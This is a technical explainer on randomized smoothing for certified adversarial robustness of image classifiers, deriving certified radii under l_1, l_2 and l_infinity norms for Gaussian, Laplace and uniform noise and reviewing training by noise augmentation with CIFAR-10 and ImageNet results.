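# Training base classifiers to enlarge certified radii under general l_p norms

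## Smoothed classifiers and certified radii

Randomized smoothing is a method for building classifiers whose predictions provably stay the same under small changes to the input. It takes an existing classifier, usually a neural network, runs it on many copies of the input with random noise added, and returns the most frequent answer. The size of the changes covered by the proof depends on how the network behaves on noisy inputs, and therefore on its training. Most research on such training uses Gaussian noise and measures changes by Euclidean distance.

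### Perturbations and norms

Image classifiers that do well on ordinary test images can fail when an attacker makes changes too small for a person to notice, called adversarial perturbations. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, defines an adversarial example in the usual way, as a point x + δ that the classifier assigns to a class other than y, where x is an input with true label y and the size of δ is at most ε.

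The size of a change to an input is measured by a norm, and three norms are common. If an attacker changes an input with three coordinates by (3, −4, 0), the l_1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, 7. The l_2 norm is the Euclidean length, 5, and the l_infinity norm is the largest absolute change, 4. The inputs within distance r of x form an l_p ball, which in two dimensions is a diamond for l_1, a disc for l_2 and a square for l_infinity.

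The norms nearly agree when there are three coordinates but can differ widely when there are thousands. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour pictures in ten classes, has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 coordinates. A change of 0.01 in every coordinate has l_infinity norm 0.01, l_2 norm 0.55 and l_1 norm 30.7. A guarantee in one norm can therefore imply very little in another. As Zhao points out, none of the three norms is a good model of what looks similar to the human eye. They are useful because they make the attacker's power explicit and reproducible.

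### Empirical defences and certificates

The best-known way to resist such attacks is adversarial training, in which the developer searches for damaging perturbations during training and teaches the network to classify the perturbed inputs correctly. This is an empirical defence, which means the evidence for it is that particular attacks fail. An attack can fail because no damaging perturbation exists or because the search was too weak to find one. The search has often been too weak. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, list a series of heuristic defences that stronger attacks later broke.

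A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within a given distance changes the prediction. Exact methods determine for each input whether a harmful perturbation exists, but when Cohen and colleagues wrote, nobody had applied them to networks with more than about 100,000 activations. Conservative methods may fail to certify an input that is safe, but they scale to larger networks. Those that analyze a network layer by layer had still not reached networks large enough for ImageNet, the standard benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes. Randomized smoothing had reached networks of that size because it does not depend on the network's internal structure.

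### The Gaussian certificate

For an input x, the smoothed classifier returns the class that the base classifier, the network that receives the noisy inputs, gives most often when random noise is added to x. The distribution of this noise, called the smoothing noise, is Gaussian in the standard case, with each coordinate drawn independently with standard deviation σ, the noise level. p_A denotes the probability that the base classifier returns the most frequent class under the noise.

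Cohen and colleagues proved that the prediction of the smoothed classifier cannot change within an l_2 distance of

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p_A)

as long as p_A exceeds one half. Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, so Φ⁻¹(p_A) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p_A of a bell curve lies. It is 0 at p_A = 0.5, about 1 at 0.84 and about 2.3 at 0.99, and it grows without limit as p_A approaches 1. R is the certified radius. Earlier proofs by Lecuyer and colleagues and by Li and colleagues gave smaller radii for the same setting.

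The theorem assumes nothing about the base classifier, which can be as irregular as a neural network. The proof works by finding the worst classifier that fits the known facts. The noisy copies of x form a round cloud of points, and all that is known is that the region where the base classifier predicts A contains a share p_A of the cloud. When an attacker moves the input by δ, the cloud moves with it. The worst classifier is the one whose region for A loses the most of the cloud in this move, among all regions that start with share p_A.

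The worst-case region for class A consists of the points where the density drops most when the noise cloud moves by δ. For Gaussian noise, the ratio of new density to old depends only on how far a point lies along the direction of δ, so this region is a half-space whose boundary is perpendicular to δ, and the attacker pushes the cloud towards that boundary. For the half-space to hold a share p_A of the original cloud, its boundary must lie σΦ⁻¹(p_A) away from x. The push shortens that distance by the length of δ, so class A keeps more than half of the cloud until the length of δ equals σΦ⁻¹(p_A) and the centre reaches the boundary. Every other base classifier with the same p_A does at least as well, so this radius holds for all of them.

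The same argument shows that nobody can improve the formula without further information, because for any perturbation longer than R, the half-space classifier matches the observed p_A but changes its prediction. For a particular network, the certified radius may still be far smaller than the true one. Cohen and colleagues construct a base classifier whose smoothed version makes the same prediction everywhere, but for which the theorem certifies only an arbitrarily small radius at one input. *MACER* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2020), a paper on training for larger radii, therefore distinguishes the robust radius, the true distance to the nearest change of prediction, from the certified radius, a lower bound on it.

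The full theorem also uses p_B, the probability of the runner-up class, and gives R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)). Estimating p_B takes little extra computation. The shorter formula, which uses only p_A, assumes the worst case, in which one rival class has all the remaining probability. If p_A is 0.45 and the strongest rival has only 0.10, the shorter formula certifies nothing and the full one certifies 0.58σ. Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, compared the two on a CIFAR-10 network at σ = 1 and found an average radius of 0.61 with p_B and 0.50 without it. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) also recommends the full formula for large noise levels, where votes spread over many classes. Most published results still use p_A alone.

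The results above are specific to Gaussian noise and the l_2 norm. Other noise distributions give other formulas and suit other norms, but p_A plays the same role.

### Certification by sampling

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so certification estimates it by random sampling. The procedure of Cohen and colleagues has become the standard one:

1. Run the base classifier on 100 noisy copies of the input and note the most frequent class. This is the candidate.
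2. Run it on 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count the votes for the candidate.
3. From the count, compute a lower bound that the true p_A exceeds with probability at least 0.999.
4. If the bound is above one half, return the candidate and the radius that the formula gives for the bound. Otherwise abstain.

The two samples must be separate. If the procedure used the same sample to pick the class and to estimate its probability, it would favour whichever class was overrepresented in that sample by chance, and the bound would no longer hold with the stated probability. Even with separate samples, the procedure has a 0.001 chance of returning too large a radius for a given input.

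The bound in step 3 is usually the Clopper–Pearson bound, which is roughly the value of p_A at which a count at least as high as the observed one has a probability of 0.001. It has no closed formula in general, as *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency* (2024) notes, but the normal approximation is close for large counts.

Suppose the input is a picture of a cat and the noise level is σ = 0.5. In a first sample of 100 noisy copies, the base classifier predicts "cat" 96 times, so "cat" is the candidate class. In a second sample of 100,000, it predicts "cat" 95,000 times, a share of 0.95 with a standard error of about 0.0007. Subtracting 3.09 standard errors, the one-sided margin for a failure probability of 0.001, gives a lower bound of about 0.948. Since Φ⁻¹(0.948) is about 1.62, the certified radius is 0.5 × 1.62 = 0.81. If pixel values are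 scaled to run from 0 to 1, no change to the picture with l_2 norm below 0.81 can alter the smoothed classifier's prediction of "cat". Such a change could shift 1,000 pixel values by about 6 brightness steps each, on a scale of 255.

Other vote counts at the same noise level give the following radii.

| Votes for the candidate out of 100,000 | Lower bound on p_A | Certified l_2 radius at σ = 0.5 |
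|---|---|---|
| 50,400 | 0.499 | none (abstain) |
| 60,000 | 0.595 | 0.12 |
| 95,000 | 0.948 | 0.81 |
| 99,900 | 0.9987 | 1.50 |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 1.91 |

The last row gives the largest Gaussian radius that can be certified with 100,000 samples, about 3.8σ. Even when all 100,000 votes agree, the lower bound on p_A is only 0.001 to the power 1/100,000, or about 0.99993, and Φ⁻¹ of that number is 3.81. This limit grows slowly with the number of samples, from 3.2σ at 10,000 to 4.35σ at a million. The table also shows that the radius nearly doubles between 95,000 and 99,900 votes, although at 95,000 the base classifier is already right on 19 noisy copies out of 20.

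Certification is slow, taking Cohen and colleagues 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds per ImageNet image on a single graphics card of the time. Prediction without a radius is much faster, since 100 samples are usually enough to identify the leading class. Voráček shortens certification by stopping as soon as there are enough samples to determine whether an input is robust at a chosen radius. On CIFAR-10, his method needed between about 500 and 2,200 samples on average, depending on the radius, with the same statistical guarantee.

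*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) takes a more radical shortcut. It replaces runs of the network on noisy inputs with samples from an analytic approximation of the network's output distribution, and gives a theoretical argument that the resulting certificates are valid. However, the approximation treats the network as linear near the input, and the confidence bound covers only the sampling error, so this is a different kind of evidence from counting the network's own predictions on noisy inputs.

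Steps 1 to 3 do not depend on the norm. They estimate the probability of one class under the chosen noise, and only the conversion from p_A to a radius changes with the noise. Voráček ran his procedure with uniform noise for l_1 and Gaussian noise for l_2.

### Certified accuracy and average certified radius

A prediction can be certified as constant and still be wrong, so measures of a classifier's overall performance also use the true labels. Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test inputs that the smoothed classifier gets right with a certified radius of at least r. Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test inputs that it gets right. In practice, this is the certified accuracy at radius zero, with abstentions counted as errors. The smoothed classifier's clean accuracy can differ considerably from the base classifier's accuracy on noiseless images.

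Cohen and colleagues measured these figures on CIFAR-10, using a separate network trained on noisy images for each noise level. The last column adds the largest radius that can be certified with 100,000 samples.

| Noise level σ | Clean accuracy | Certified at l_2 radius 0.25 | at 0.5 | at 1.0 | at 1.5 | Largest possible radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 83% | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.46 |
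| 0.25 | 77% | 61% | 42% | 0% | 0% | 0.95 |
| 0.50 | 66% | 55% | 43% | 22% | 8% | 1.91 |
| 1.00 | 47% | 41% | 34% | 22% | 14% | 3.81 |

The zeros in the first two rows come from the ceiling and don't reflect the quality of the networks. Because the radius is proportional to σ, more noise makes larger radii possible, but it also hides more of the image, and clean accuracy in the table falls from 83% to 47%.

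Because one classifier may have higher certified accuracy than another at some radii and lower at others, many papers also report a single number, the average certified radius (ACR). This is the mean certified radius over the test set, with misclassified inputs and abstentions counted as zero. Suppose a smoothed classifier is tested on four inputs. It gets two right, with radii 0.8 and 0.3, abstains on the third, and gets the fourth wrong with a radius of 1.2. The ACR is (0.8 + 0.3 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.275, clean accuracy is 50%, and certified accuracy at radius 0.5 is 25%. Zhai and colleagues point out that the ACR equals the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius. For CIFAR-10 networks with plain noise training, they report an ACR of 0.416 at σ = 0.25, 0.491 at σ = 0.5 and 0.458 at σ = 1.0, so past some point more noise lowers the ACR. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Average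 Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, argue for abandoning the measure because it rewards gains on inputs that are already easy.

### What training can change

For fixed noise, the certified radius depends on the base classifier only through p_A. The network's architecture, its confidence and its record against actual attacks do not enter the formula. Training can therefore enlarge certified radii only by making the base classifier return the correct class on a larger share of noisy copies. Raising p_A on a wrong class does not help, because a misclassified input is counted as having radius zero.

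A network trained only on clean images is poorly prepared for smoothing, because the noise is far larger than the perturbations it protects against and produces inputs unlike any the network has seen. In d dimensions, Gaussian noise has a typical l_2 length of about σ times the square root of d. For a CIFAR-10 image at σ = 0.5, that is about 28, while the largest radius that can be certified at that noise level with the usual 100,000 samples is 1.91. Almost none of the noisy copies lie near the original image, and Cohen and colleagues observe that the distributions of noisy and natural images have practically no overlap.

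*Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020) measured the effect in the l_2 norm by smoothing standard networks without any preparation. On ImageNet, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 4%, compared with 52% for a network trained on noisy images. On CIFAR-10 at radius 0.25, it was 7%, compared with 59%. The smoothed standard network's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 10%, the same as random guessing among ten classes.

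## How the noise distribution sets the radius in each norm

The Gaussian radius σΦ⁻¹(p_A) comes from a worst-case argument that works for any noise with a density. The shape of the worst-case region depends on the noise, and so does the formula that turns p_A into a radius. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan et al., 2020) applies the argument to more than a dozen families of noise against attacks in the l_1, l_2 and l_infinity norms.

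### The growth function

For general noise, it is easiest to track the total probability of the wrong classes, which is 1 − p_A before an attack. The prediction does not change as long as this probability stays below one half after the attacker shifts the noise distribution by δ.

The growth function G(t, δ) is the largest share of the moved cloud that any region can hold if it held a share t before the move. With x at the origin and q for the noise distribution,

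G(t, δ) = the supremum of q(U − δ) over all regions U with q(U) = t.

The certified radius is the largest r for which G(1 − p_A, δ) stays below 1/2 for every δ of norm less than r. This condition depends on the noise only through q, and on the norm only through the set of perturbations δ the attacker can use. The same sample of 100,000 votes therefore yields a radius in every norm for which the growth function of that noise is known.

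The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about statistical tests, identifies the worst region. It consists of the points where the ratio of new density to old is highest, with just enough points to hold a share t of the old cloud. *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (2022) therefore calls the standard method Neyman–Pearson-based certification. For most noise other than the Gaussian, the worst region has an awkward shape in thousands of dimensions, and nobody can integrate over it directly. Yang and colleagues offer two ways around this problem.

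The level set method slices the worst region along surfaces of constant noise density, called level sets, which are spheres for Gaussian noise. If all the level sets are spheres or cubes, the method can compute how much of each belongs to the worst region and add up the pieces. For each radius in a list, the algorithm searches for the density ratio at which the worst region holds exactly half of the moved cloud, then records the share that this region held before the move. This produces a lookup table from p_A to radius. The radii are as large as p_A alone can justify, but the method gives no formula for them.

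The differential method follows the attack in infinitesimal steps. Let g(t) be the fastest rate, per unit of distance, at which a region with share t can gain share, over all regions and all directions of attack in the chosen norm. (Yang and colleagues write Φ(t) for this rate, which would clash with the normal distribution function.) As the cloud moves, the wrong classes' share climbs from 1 − p_A at a rate of at most g, so a climb from t to t + dt takes a distance of at least dt/g(t). Adding these distances up to one half gives

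R = ∫ dt / g(t), from t = 1 − p_A to t = 1/2.

The differential radius R is calculated in the same way as the shortest possible journey time from the speed limits along a road. R may be smaller than the exact radius, because the worst region for one step may not be the worst for the next. In practice the difference is very small. For one noise distribution with spherical level sets, Yang and colleagues found that the differential radius was very slightly smaller than the exact one in 2 and 4 dimensions and indistinguishable from it in 32 and 1,024.

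### Uniform noise against l_1 attacks

Uniform noise adds an independent random number between −λ and λ to each coordinate, with all values equally likely. The noise therefore fills a cube with sides of length 2λ, and the l_1 radius follows from elementary geometry.

1. An attack moves the cube by δ. Along coordinate i, the old and new cubes still share a fraction 1 − |δ_i|/(2λ) of their side. The fraction of the volume that they share is the product of these terms.
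2. The fraction of the new cube that lies outside the old one is 1 minus that product. It is at most the sum of the |δ_i|/(2λ), since the probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities. That sum is the l_1 norm of δ divided by 2λ.
3. Where the cubes overlap, the density is the same before and after, so the wrong classes gain nothing there. About the newly covered space p_A gives no information, and in the worst case the wrong classes own all of it. Their share rises from 1 − p_A to at most 1 − p_A + ‖δ‖₁/(2λ).
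4. This is below one half as long as ‖δ‖₁ is below 2λ(p_A − 1/2).

The radius is therefore R = 2λ(p_A − 1/2), which Yang and colleagues credit to Lee and colleagues (2019). It is exact because the inequality in step 2 becomes an equality when an attack changes a single coordinate. In the differential method, g(t) is 1/(2λ) for every t, so the integral is 2λ times the length of the interval from 1 − p_A to 1/2.

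The radius can never exceed λ, however reliable the base classifier is, because shifting the cube by λ along one coordinate already puts half of it outside the original cube.

*Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for L_1 Certified Robustness* (Levine and Feizi, 2021) applies the inequality in step 2 to a different kind of noise. Each coordinate has a value in [0, 1]. When λ is at least 0.5, the method draws a cut point between 0 and 2λ for each coordinate and replaces the value with the midpoint of the piece of [0, 1] in which it falls. Two inputs that differ by δ_i in a coordinate receive different replacements only if the cut falls between them, which has probability |δ_i|/(2λ). The same sum then gives the same radius. The inequality holds even when the cut points of different coordinates depend on each other, so all coordinates can share one source of randomness. That leaves few enough cases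 to run the base classifier on every one and compute p_A exactly, without sampling.

### Three kinds of noise at equal variance

Laplace noise has a density proportional to exp(−|z|/λ) in each coordinate. Shifting the input by δ changes the noise density at any point by a factor of at most exp(‖δ‖₁/λ), so the total probability of the wrong classes can grow from 1 − p_A by at most the same factor. It stays below one half while ‖δ‖₁ is below λ ln(1/(2(1 − p_A))). Teng and colleagues proved this radius in 2019, and *Black-Box Certification with Randomized Smoothing* (2020) derives the same radius from a general optimization argument.

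The Gaussian, Laplace and uniform radii in l_1 are all cases of one theorem. Yang and colleagues prove it for noise with independent, identically distributed coordinates whose density is symmetric and log-concave, meaning that its logarithm never curves upwards. For such noise, the certified l_1 radius is exactly the p_A quantile of the noise in a single coordinate, so at p_A = 0.9 it is the 90th percentile. This holds because a worst-case perturbation of fixed l_1 norm changes only one coordinate, which reduces the problem to shifting a one-dimensional density past a threshold.

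A fair comparison needs a common scale. The usual choice is the noise level σ, which equals √2 × λ for Laplace noise and λ/√3 for uniform noise. At σ = 1 the formulas give these l_1 radii:

| p_A | Gaussian | Laplace | Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 1.28 | 1.14 | 1.39 |
| 0.99 | 2.33 | 2.77 | 1.70 |
| 0.999 | 3.09 | 4.39 | 1.73 |
| 0.99993 (all of 100,000 votes) | 3.81 | 6.28 | 1.73 |

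Uniform noise gives the largest radius for p_A up to about 0.93, Gaussian noise between about 0.93 and 0.95, and Laplace noise from about 0.95. Laplace noise overtakes uniform noise at high p_A because the wrong classes' probability t grows at a rate of t/λ under Laplace noise, which is very slow when t starts near zero. Under uniform noise, t grows at the same rate wherever it starts.

Uniform noise may still suit a good base classifier, despite the last rows of the table, because a developer can choose a different σ for each noise. All three radii are proportional to σ, and uniform noise at σ = 2 with p_A = 0.9 certifies 2.77, the same radius as Laplace noise at σ = 1 with p_A = 0.99. Whether a larger σ can make up the difference in practice depends on how far p_A falls as σ grows, which in turn depends on how well networks learn under each noise. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in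 *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, warn that noise with a large variance may badly damage the smoothed classifier, because pixel values range only from 0 to 1.

Uniform noise still gave higher certified accuracy than Laplace noise in l_1 experiments. Yang and colleagues trained networks with noise augmentation at a series of noise levels and reported the best certified accuracy at any level for each radius. At l_1 radius 2, uniform noise reached 43% on CIFAR-10 and 42% on ImageNet, compared with 16% and 26% for Laplace noise. The researchers stopped at σ = 1.5 for most distributions, but had to go up to σ = 3.5 to find the best results at large radii for uniform noise and other noise with cubical level sets. At σ = 3.5, uniform noise shifts each pixel by up to six times its full range.

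### Radii in the other norms

The next table lists the formulas for the three norms, where d is the number of coordinates. Every entry is derived from p_A rather than measured.

| Noise | l_1 radius | l_2 radius | l_infinity radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | σΦ⁻¹(p_A) | σΦ⁻¹(p_A) | σΦ⁻¹(p_A)/√d |
| Laplace, λ = σ/√2 | λ ln(1/(2(1 − p_A))) | at least the l_1 radius divided by √d | about λΦ⁻¹(p_A)/√d for large d |
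| Uniform on a cube, λ = √3 × σ | 2λ(p_A − 1/2) | at least the l_1 radius divided by √d | 2λ(1 − (3/2 − p_A)^(1/d)) |

Yang and colleagues give no l_2 formula for Laplace noise or for uniform noise on a cube. The entries here use only the fact that an l_2 ball of radius r fits inside an l_1 ball of radius r√d, so the true radii may be larger. *UniCR* (2022), which computes radii numerically for arbitrary noise and any l_p norm, also describes the Laplace radii for l_2 and l_infinity as difficult to derive. Its search closely reproduces the known formulas, such as those for Gaussian noise in l_2 and Laplace noise in l_1, but finds no radius for Laplace noise in l_2 and l_infinity when p_A is low.

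The l_infinity entry for uniform noise comes from step 1 of the derivation above. An l_infinity attacker can move every coordinate by r at once, which leaves an overlap of (1 − r/(2λ))^d, and solving for r gives the formula. For large d, the radius is close to (2λ/d) × ln(1/(3/2 − p_A)), so it shrinks as 1/d, while the Gaussian and Laplace radii shrink only as 1/√d. On a CIFAR-10 image, with 3,072 coordinates, σ = 1 and p_A = 0.99, the l_infinity radius is 0.042 for Gaussian noise, 0.030 for Laplace noise and 0.0008 for uniform noise. On the scale of 255 brightness steps, these radii are about 11 steps, 8 steps and a fifth of one step, so uniform noise is nearly useless for l_infinity even though it did best in the l_1 experiments.

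Since most training methods have published results only for l_2, a general conversion from an l_2 radius is useful. If R is a certified l_2 radius, then the l_p radius is at least

- R, for p from 1 to 2;
- R × d^(1/p − 1/2), for p above 2.

For p up to 2, a perturbation's l_2 norm is never larger than its l_p norm, so every perturbation with l_p norm below R also has l_2 norm below R. For p above 2, the l_2 norm can be larger than the l_p norm by a factor of up to d^(1/2 − 1/p), which it reaches when all coordinates change by the same amount. *Extensions and limitations of randomized smoothing for robustness guarantees* (Hayes, 2020) uses the general form of this inequality to move between norms.

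For a CIFAR-10 image, the factor is 0.26 for l_3, 0.13 for l_4 and 0.018 for l_infinity. The cat picture with an l_2 radius of 0.81 therefore also has an l_1 radius of 0.81, and its l_infinity radius is 0.0146, or nearly four brightness steps.

Gaussian noise is spherically symmetric, so its growth function depends on δ only through the Euclidean length, and the converted radius is the largest that can be certified from p_A in each l_p norm. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) accordingly uses the same closed-form Gaussian bounds for l_1 and l_2, and refers readers to the recipe of Yang and colleagues for other noise. A published l_2 result with Gaussian noise is therefore also an l_1 result, with the same certified accuracy at the same radius and no new experiment. That l_1 result may still be weak compared with one from a network trained for uniform noise.

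### Certificates from f-divergences

Dvijotham, Hayes and colleagues (2020) had already introduced another general method before Yang and colleagues wrote, in *A Framework for Robustness Certification of Smoothed Classifiers Using F-Divergences*. They measure how far the shifted noise distribution differs from the original using f-divergences, a family of measures of the difference between two distributions that includes the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. They first work out how large the divergence can become for attacks within a given radius. Then they solve a small convex optimization problem to find the worst case for the smoothed classifier among all distributions within that divergence. *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing* (2024) notes that this widened the range of noise distributions and norms that randomized smoothing could handle.

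The resulting radius is smaller because the second step covers every distribution within the given divergence, including many that no attacker could produce by moving the input. Using all the hockey-stick divergences, one for each threshold on the density ratio, removes this loss, but that is impractical for most noise, and Dvijotham and colleagues do it only for Gaussians.

Under Hayes's formulas, a single divergence can certify a much smaller radius than the exact one. For Gaussian noise at σ = 1 and p_A = 0.9, the chi-squared divergence certifies an l_2 radius of 1.01, while the exact radius is 1.28. For Laplace noise at the same p_A, the KL divergence certifies an l_1 radius of 0.51λ, less than a third of the exact 1.61λ.

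The first step also needs a separate calculation for each pair of noise and norm. According to Yang and colleagues, Dvijotham and colleagues could do this calculation for noise with density proportional to exp(−‖x‖_p) only against attacks in the same l_p norm. The differential method also handles mismatched pairs, such as Laplace noise against l_infinity attacks. However, the f-divergence framework has a variant that collects more information about the base classifier than p_A, which can certify larger radii but takes about 100 times as much computation.

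### The best noise shape for a norm

Step 3 of the derivation for the cube works for uniform noise on a region of any shape. When an attack moves the region, the wrong classes gain at most the probability of the part that lies outside the original region. For a short move and a convex region, the volume of that part is about the length of the move times the area of the region's shadow in the direction of the move. At a fixed volume, the best region minimizes the largest such product over all attacks of norm 1. The volume has to be fixed because spreading the noise more widely always slows the growth in the wrong classes' probability, so there would otherwise be no best region.

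The best region for l_1 attacks is the cube, not the l_1 ball. Yang and colleagues prove that the best region for l_1, l_2 and l_infinity is the norm's Wulff crystal, named after George Wulff, who in 1901 described the shape that minimizes the surface energy of a crystal of given volume. Up to scale, the Wulff crystal is the set of all sums formed by treating the corners of the norm's unit ball as vectors, multiplying each by any number between 0 and 1, and adding the results. For l_1, the corners lie on the coordinate axes and the sums fill a cube. For l_2, every boundary point counts as a corner and the sums fill a ball. For l_infinity, the crystal is a rhombus in two dimensions and a rhombic dodecahedron in three, and in high dimensions it has no simpler description than this construction.

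The proof relies on the classical theorem that the Wulff crystal has the least surface energy among all regions of the same volume. The growth for the worst corner is at least the average growth over all corners, and that average is a surface energy of the noise region, so the crystal minimizes it. The crystal also has the same symmetries as the norm's unit ball, so an attack towards any corner produces the same growth, and the crystal's worst-case growth equals its average.

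Yang and colleagues also calculate the growth rates for three standard shapes of volume 1 when d is large. Lower values mean larger radii.

| Region that holds the noise | Growth under l_1 attacks | Growth under l_infinity attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Cube | 1 | d |
| Ball | 1.65 | 1.65√d |
| l_1 ball | 2.72 | 2.17√d |

The Wulff crystal for l_infinity is too complicated to sample from in high dimensions. Yang and colleagues estimate, by a partly heuristic calculation, that its growth rate is 1.65√d, the same as the ball's, so round noise is about as good as any shape for l_infinity.

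For non-uniform noise, the theorem says that among symmetric densities whose level sets enclose the same volumes, those with level sets shaped like the Wulff crystal have the lowest growth rate at t = 1/2. This result covers only inputs that the smoothed classifier barely gets right, with p_A just above one half, and does not extend to more reliable predictions. The ranking of distributions can change as p_A increases. At σ = 1, uniform noise on a cube gives a larger l_1 radius than Laplace noise when p_A = 0.6, but a much smaller one when p_A = 0.99.

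Experiments are therefore needed to show whether the shape matters over the whole range of p_A in a test set. For l_1, Yang and colleagues tried two other families with cubical level sets, one with exponential tails and one with power-law tails. After tuning, both roughly matched uniform noise on CIFAR-10 but did not beat it, while noise with other level sets did worse. For l_2, several spherical distributions performed about as well as the Gaussian but no better. For l_infinity, spherical noise beat both cubical noise and noise shaped like the l_1 ball, as expected from the growth rates.

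Heavier tails bring little gain here, although they give Laplace noise its large radii at high p_A. This is because in high dimensions almost all of the noise lies close to a single level set, and two distributions that concentrate near the same level set have nearly the same radii. For example, noise with density proportional to exp(−‖x‖_∞/λ) has an l_1 radius of 2dλ(p_A − 1/2) as long as p_A is at most 1 − 1/(2d). For a CIFAR-10 image, this agrees with the uniform radius at equal σ to within a tenth of a percent until p_A exceeds 0.9998. Zhang and colleagues had suggested countering the concentration near one level set by moving more of the noise towards the origin, but Yang and colleagues found that a spike in the density there only reduces the radii.

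The formulas account for only part of uniform noise's lead in the l_1 experiments. Yang and colleagues attribute much more of it to how well networks train under the noise.

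## Training on noisy inputs

The simplest way to raise p_A is noise augmentation, which trains the base classifier on the kind of input it will receive during certification. At every training step, the developer adds newly sampled smoothing noise to each image and trains the network to predict the original image's label. Cohen and colleagues adopted this procedure from Lecuyer and colleagues, using Gaussian noise with the same σ in training and certification. They suspected that training directly for certified accuracy at a chosen radius could work better.

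### How a low loss raises p_A

For an input x with true label y, the loss is

L = −log f(x + δ)_y,

where δ is a draw from the smoothing noise and f(x + δ)_y is the probability that the network assigns to y on the noisy input. This is the ordinary cross-entropy loss for classification, with x + δ in place of x.

Certification counts only which class comes first on each noisy copy and ignores the probabilities. A low loss nevertheless guarantees many correct votes. When the network predicts a wrong class, that class has at least as much probability as y, so y has at most one half and the loss is at least log 2, or about 0.69. The average loss over the noise is therefore at least 0.69 times the share of wrong votes, and

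p_A ≥ 1 − (average loss)/0.69.

For example, an average loss of 0.05 on an image means that at least 92.8% of the votes are correct.

This argument applies to noise of any shape, so to train for another norm, a developer changes only the distribution of δ. At σ = 0.5, a p_A of 0.928 gives an l_2 radius of 0.73 with Gaussian noise and an l_1 radius of 0.74 with uniform noise. The bound holds only for images on which the loss is low, so a network that has memorized its training images may have a much lower p_A on new ones.

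A similar-looking loss, −log E[f(x + δ)]_y, averages the network's predictions over the noise before taking the logarithm. If the network gives the true class a probability of 0.9 on one noisy copy and 0.1 on another, the average prediction is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. Noise augmentation instead averages the two losses, 0.11 and 2.30, which gives 1.20.

Noise augmentation also weights the cross-entropy gradients of all copies equally, while the averaged loss weights each one in proportion to the probability that the network already gives the true class. In the averaged loss, the copy with 0.9 therefore counts nine times as much as the copy with 0.1, although only the second is misclassified. The averaged loss also needs several noisy copies of each image at every step, because with a single copy the two losses are identical. Yang and colleagues found that training with the averaged loss was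 slower and gave no better results.

### Results in the l_1 norm

Networks depend on noise augmentation as heavily in l_1 as in l_2. Lin and colleagues trained networks with and without noise augmentation, then smoothed them with uniform noise. At l_1 radius 0.5, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 69.8% with augmentation and 10.2% without it. On ImageNet, the figures were 53.6% and 5.7%. Without augmentation, CIFAR-10 accuracy stays between 9% and 11% at every radius up to 3, about what a classifier would score by giving the same answer to every image.

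The l_1 comparison by Yang and colleagues, cited earlier for radius 2, covered radii up to 4. They used a Wide ResNet for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet, both standard convolutional networks. The table gives the certified accuracy of the best network at each l_1 radius.

| Dataset and noise | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, uniform | 70% | 59% | 43% | 27% | 18% |
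| CIFAR-10, Laplace | 61% | 39% | 16% | 7% | 3% |
| ImageNet, uniform | 55% | 49% | 42% | 33% | 25% |
| ImageNet, Laplace | 48% | 40% | 26% | 19% | 14% |

Uniform noise gives the highest certified accuracy at every radius, and on CIFAR-10 its accuracy at radius 4 is six times that of Laplace noise. Weak training does not explain the low accuracy with Laplace noise, because Yang and colleagues used noise augmentation alone and matched the results that Teng and colleagues, who proposed the Laplace certificate, got with adversarial training.

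### Why uniform noise does better

The lead of uniform noise could have two causes. At equal σ, its formula gives a larger l_1 radius than the Laplace formula unless p_A is very high. Networks might also reach a higher p_A under uniform noise. Yang and colleagues separated the two effects on CIFAR-10 by repeating the comparison with simpler networks.

The simplest network was fully connected, with two hidden layers. Every unit receives every pixel value, and nothing in the design encodes which pixels are neighbours. At a given σ, its clean accuracy was the same under Gaussian, Laplace and uniform noise. Uniform noise still gave the highest certified accuracy, but by a smaller margin than with the Wide ResNet. Since the network learned equally well under all three, this margin comes from the formula for the certified radius.

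AlexNet, an early convolutional network, was much more accurate under uniform noise than under the other two noise types at the same σ. The difference was larger with the Wide ResNet. Architectures better suited to images gained more from uniform noise, which is why Yang and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to learning. The Wide ResNet results also show the formula's contribution. Among Wide ResNets with the same training accuracy under noise, those with uniform noise had clearly higher certified accuracy at l_1 radius 0.25, except where training accuracy was close to 100%.

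Two further experiments applied a fixed rotation to the 3,072-dimensional space of pixel values. This replaces each pixel value with a mixture of all the values, rather than turning the picture, and preserves the Euclidean distances between images. The l_1 certificates no longer apply after the rotation, so the researchers compared only the Wide ResNet's classification accuracy.

- They rotated the images and added ordinary noise. The advantage of uniform noise shrank but did not disappear.
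- They left the images alone and rotated the noise. The advantage disappeared.

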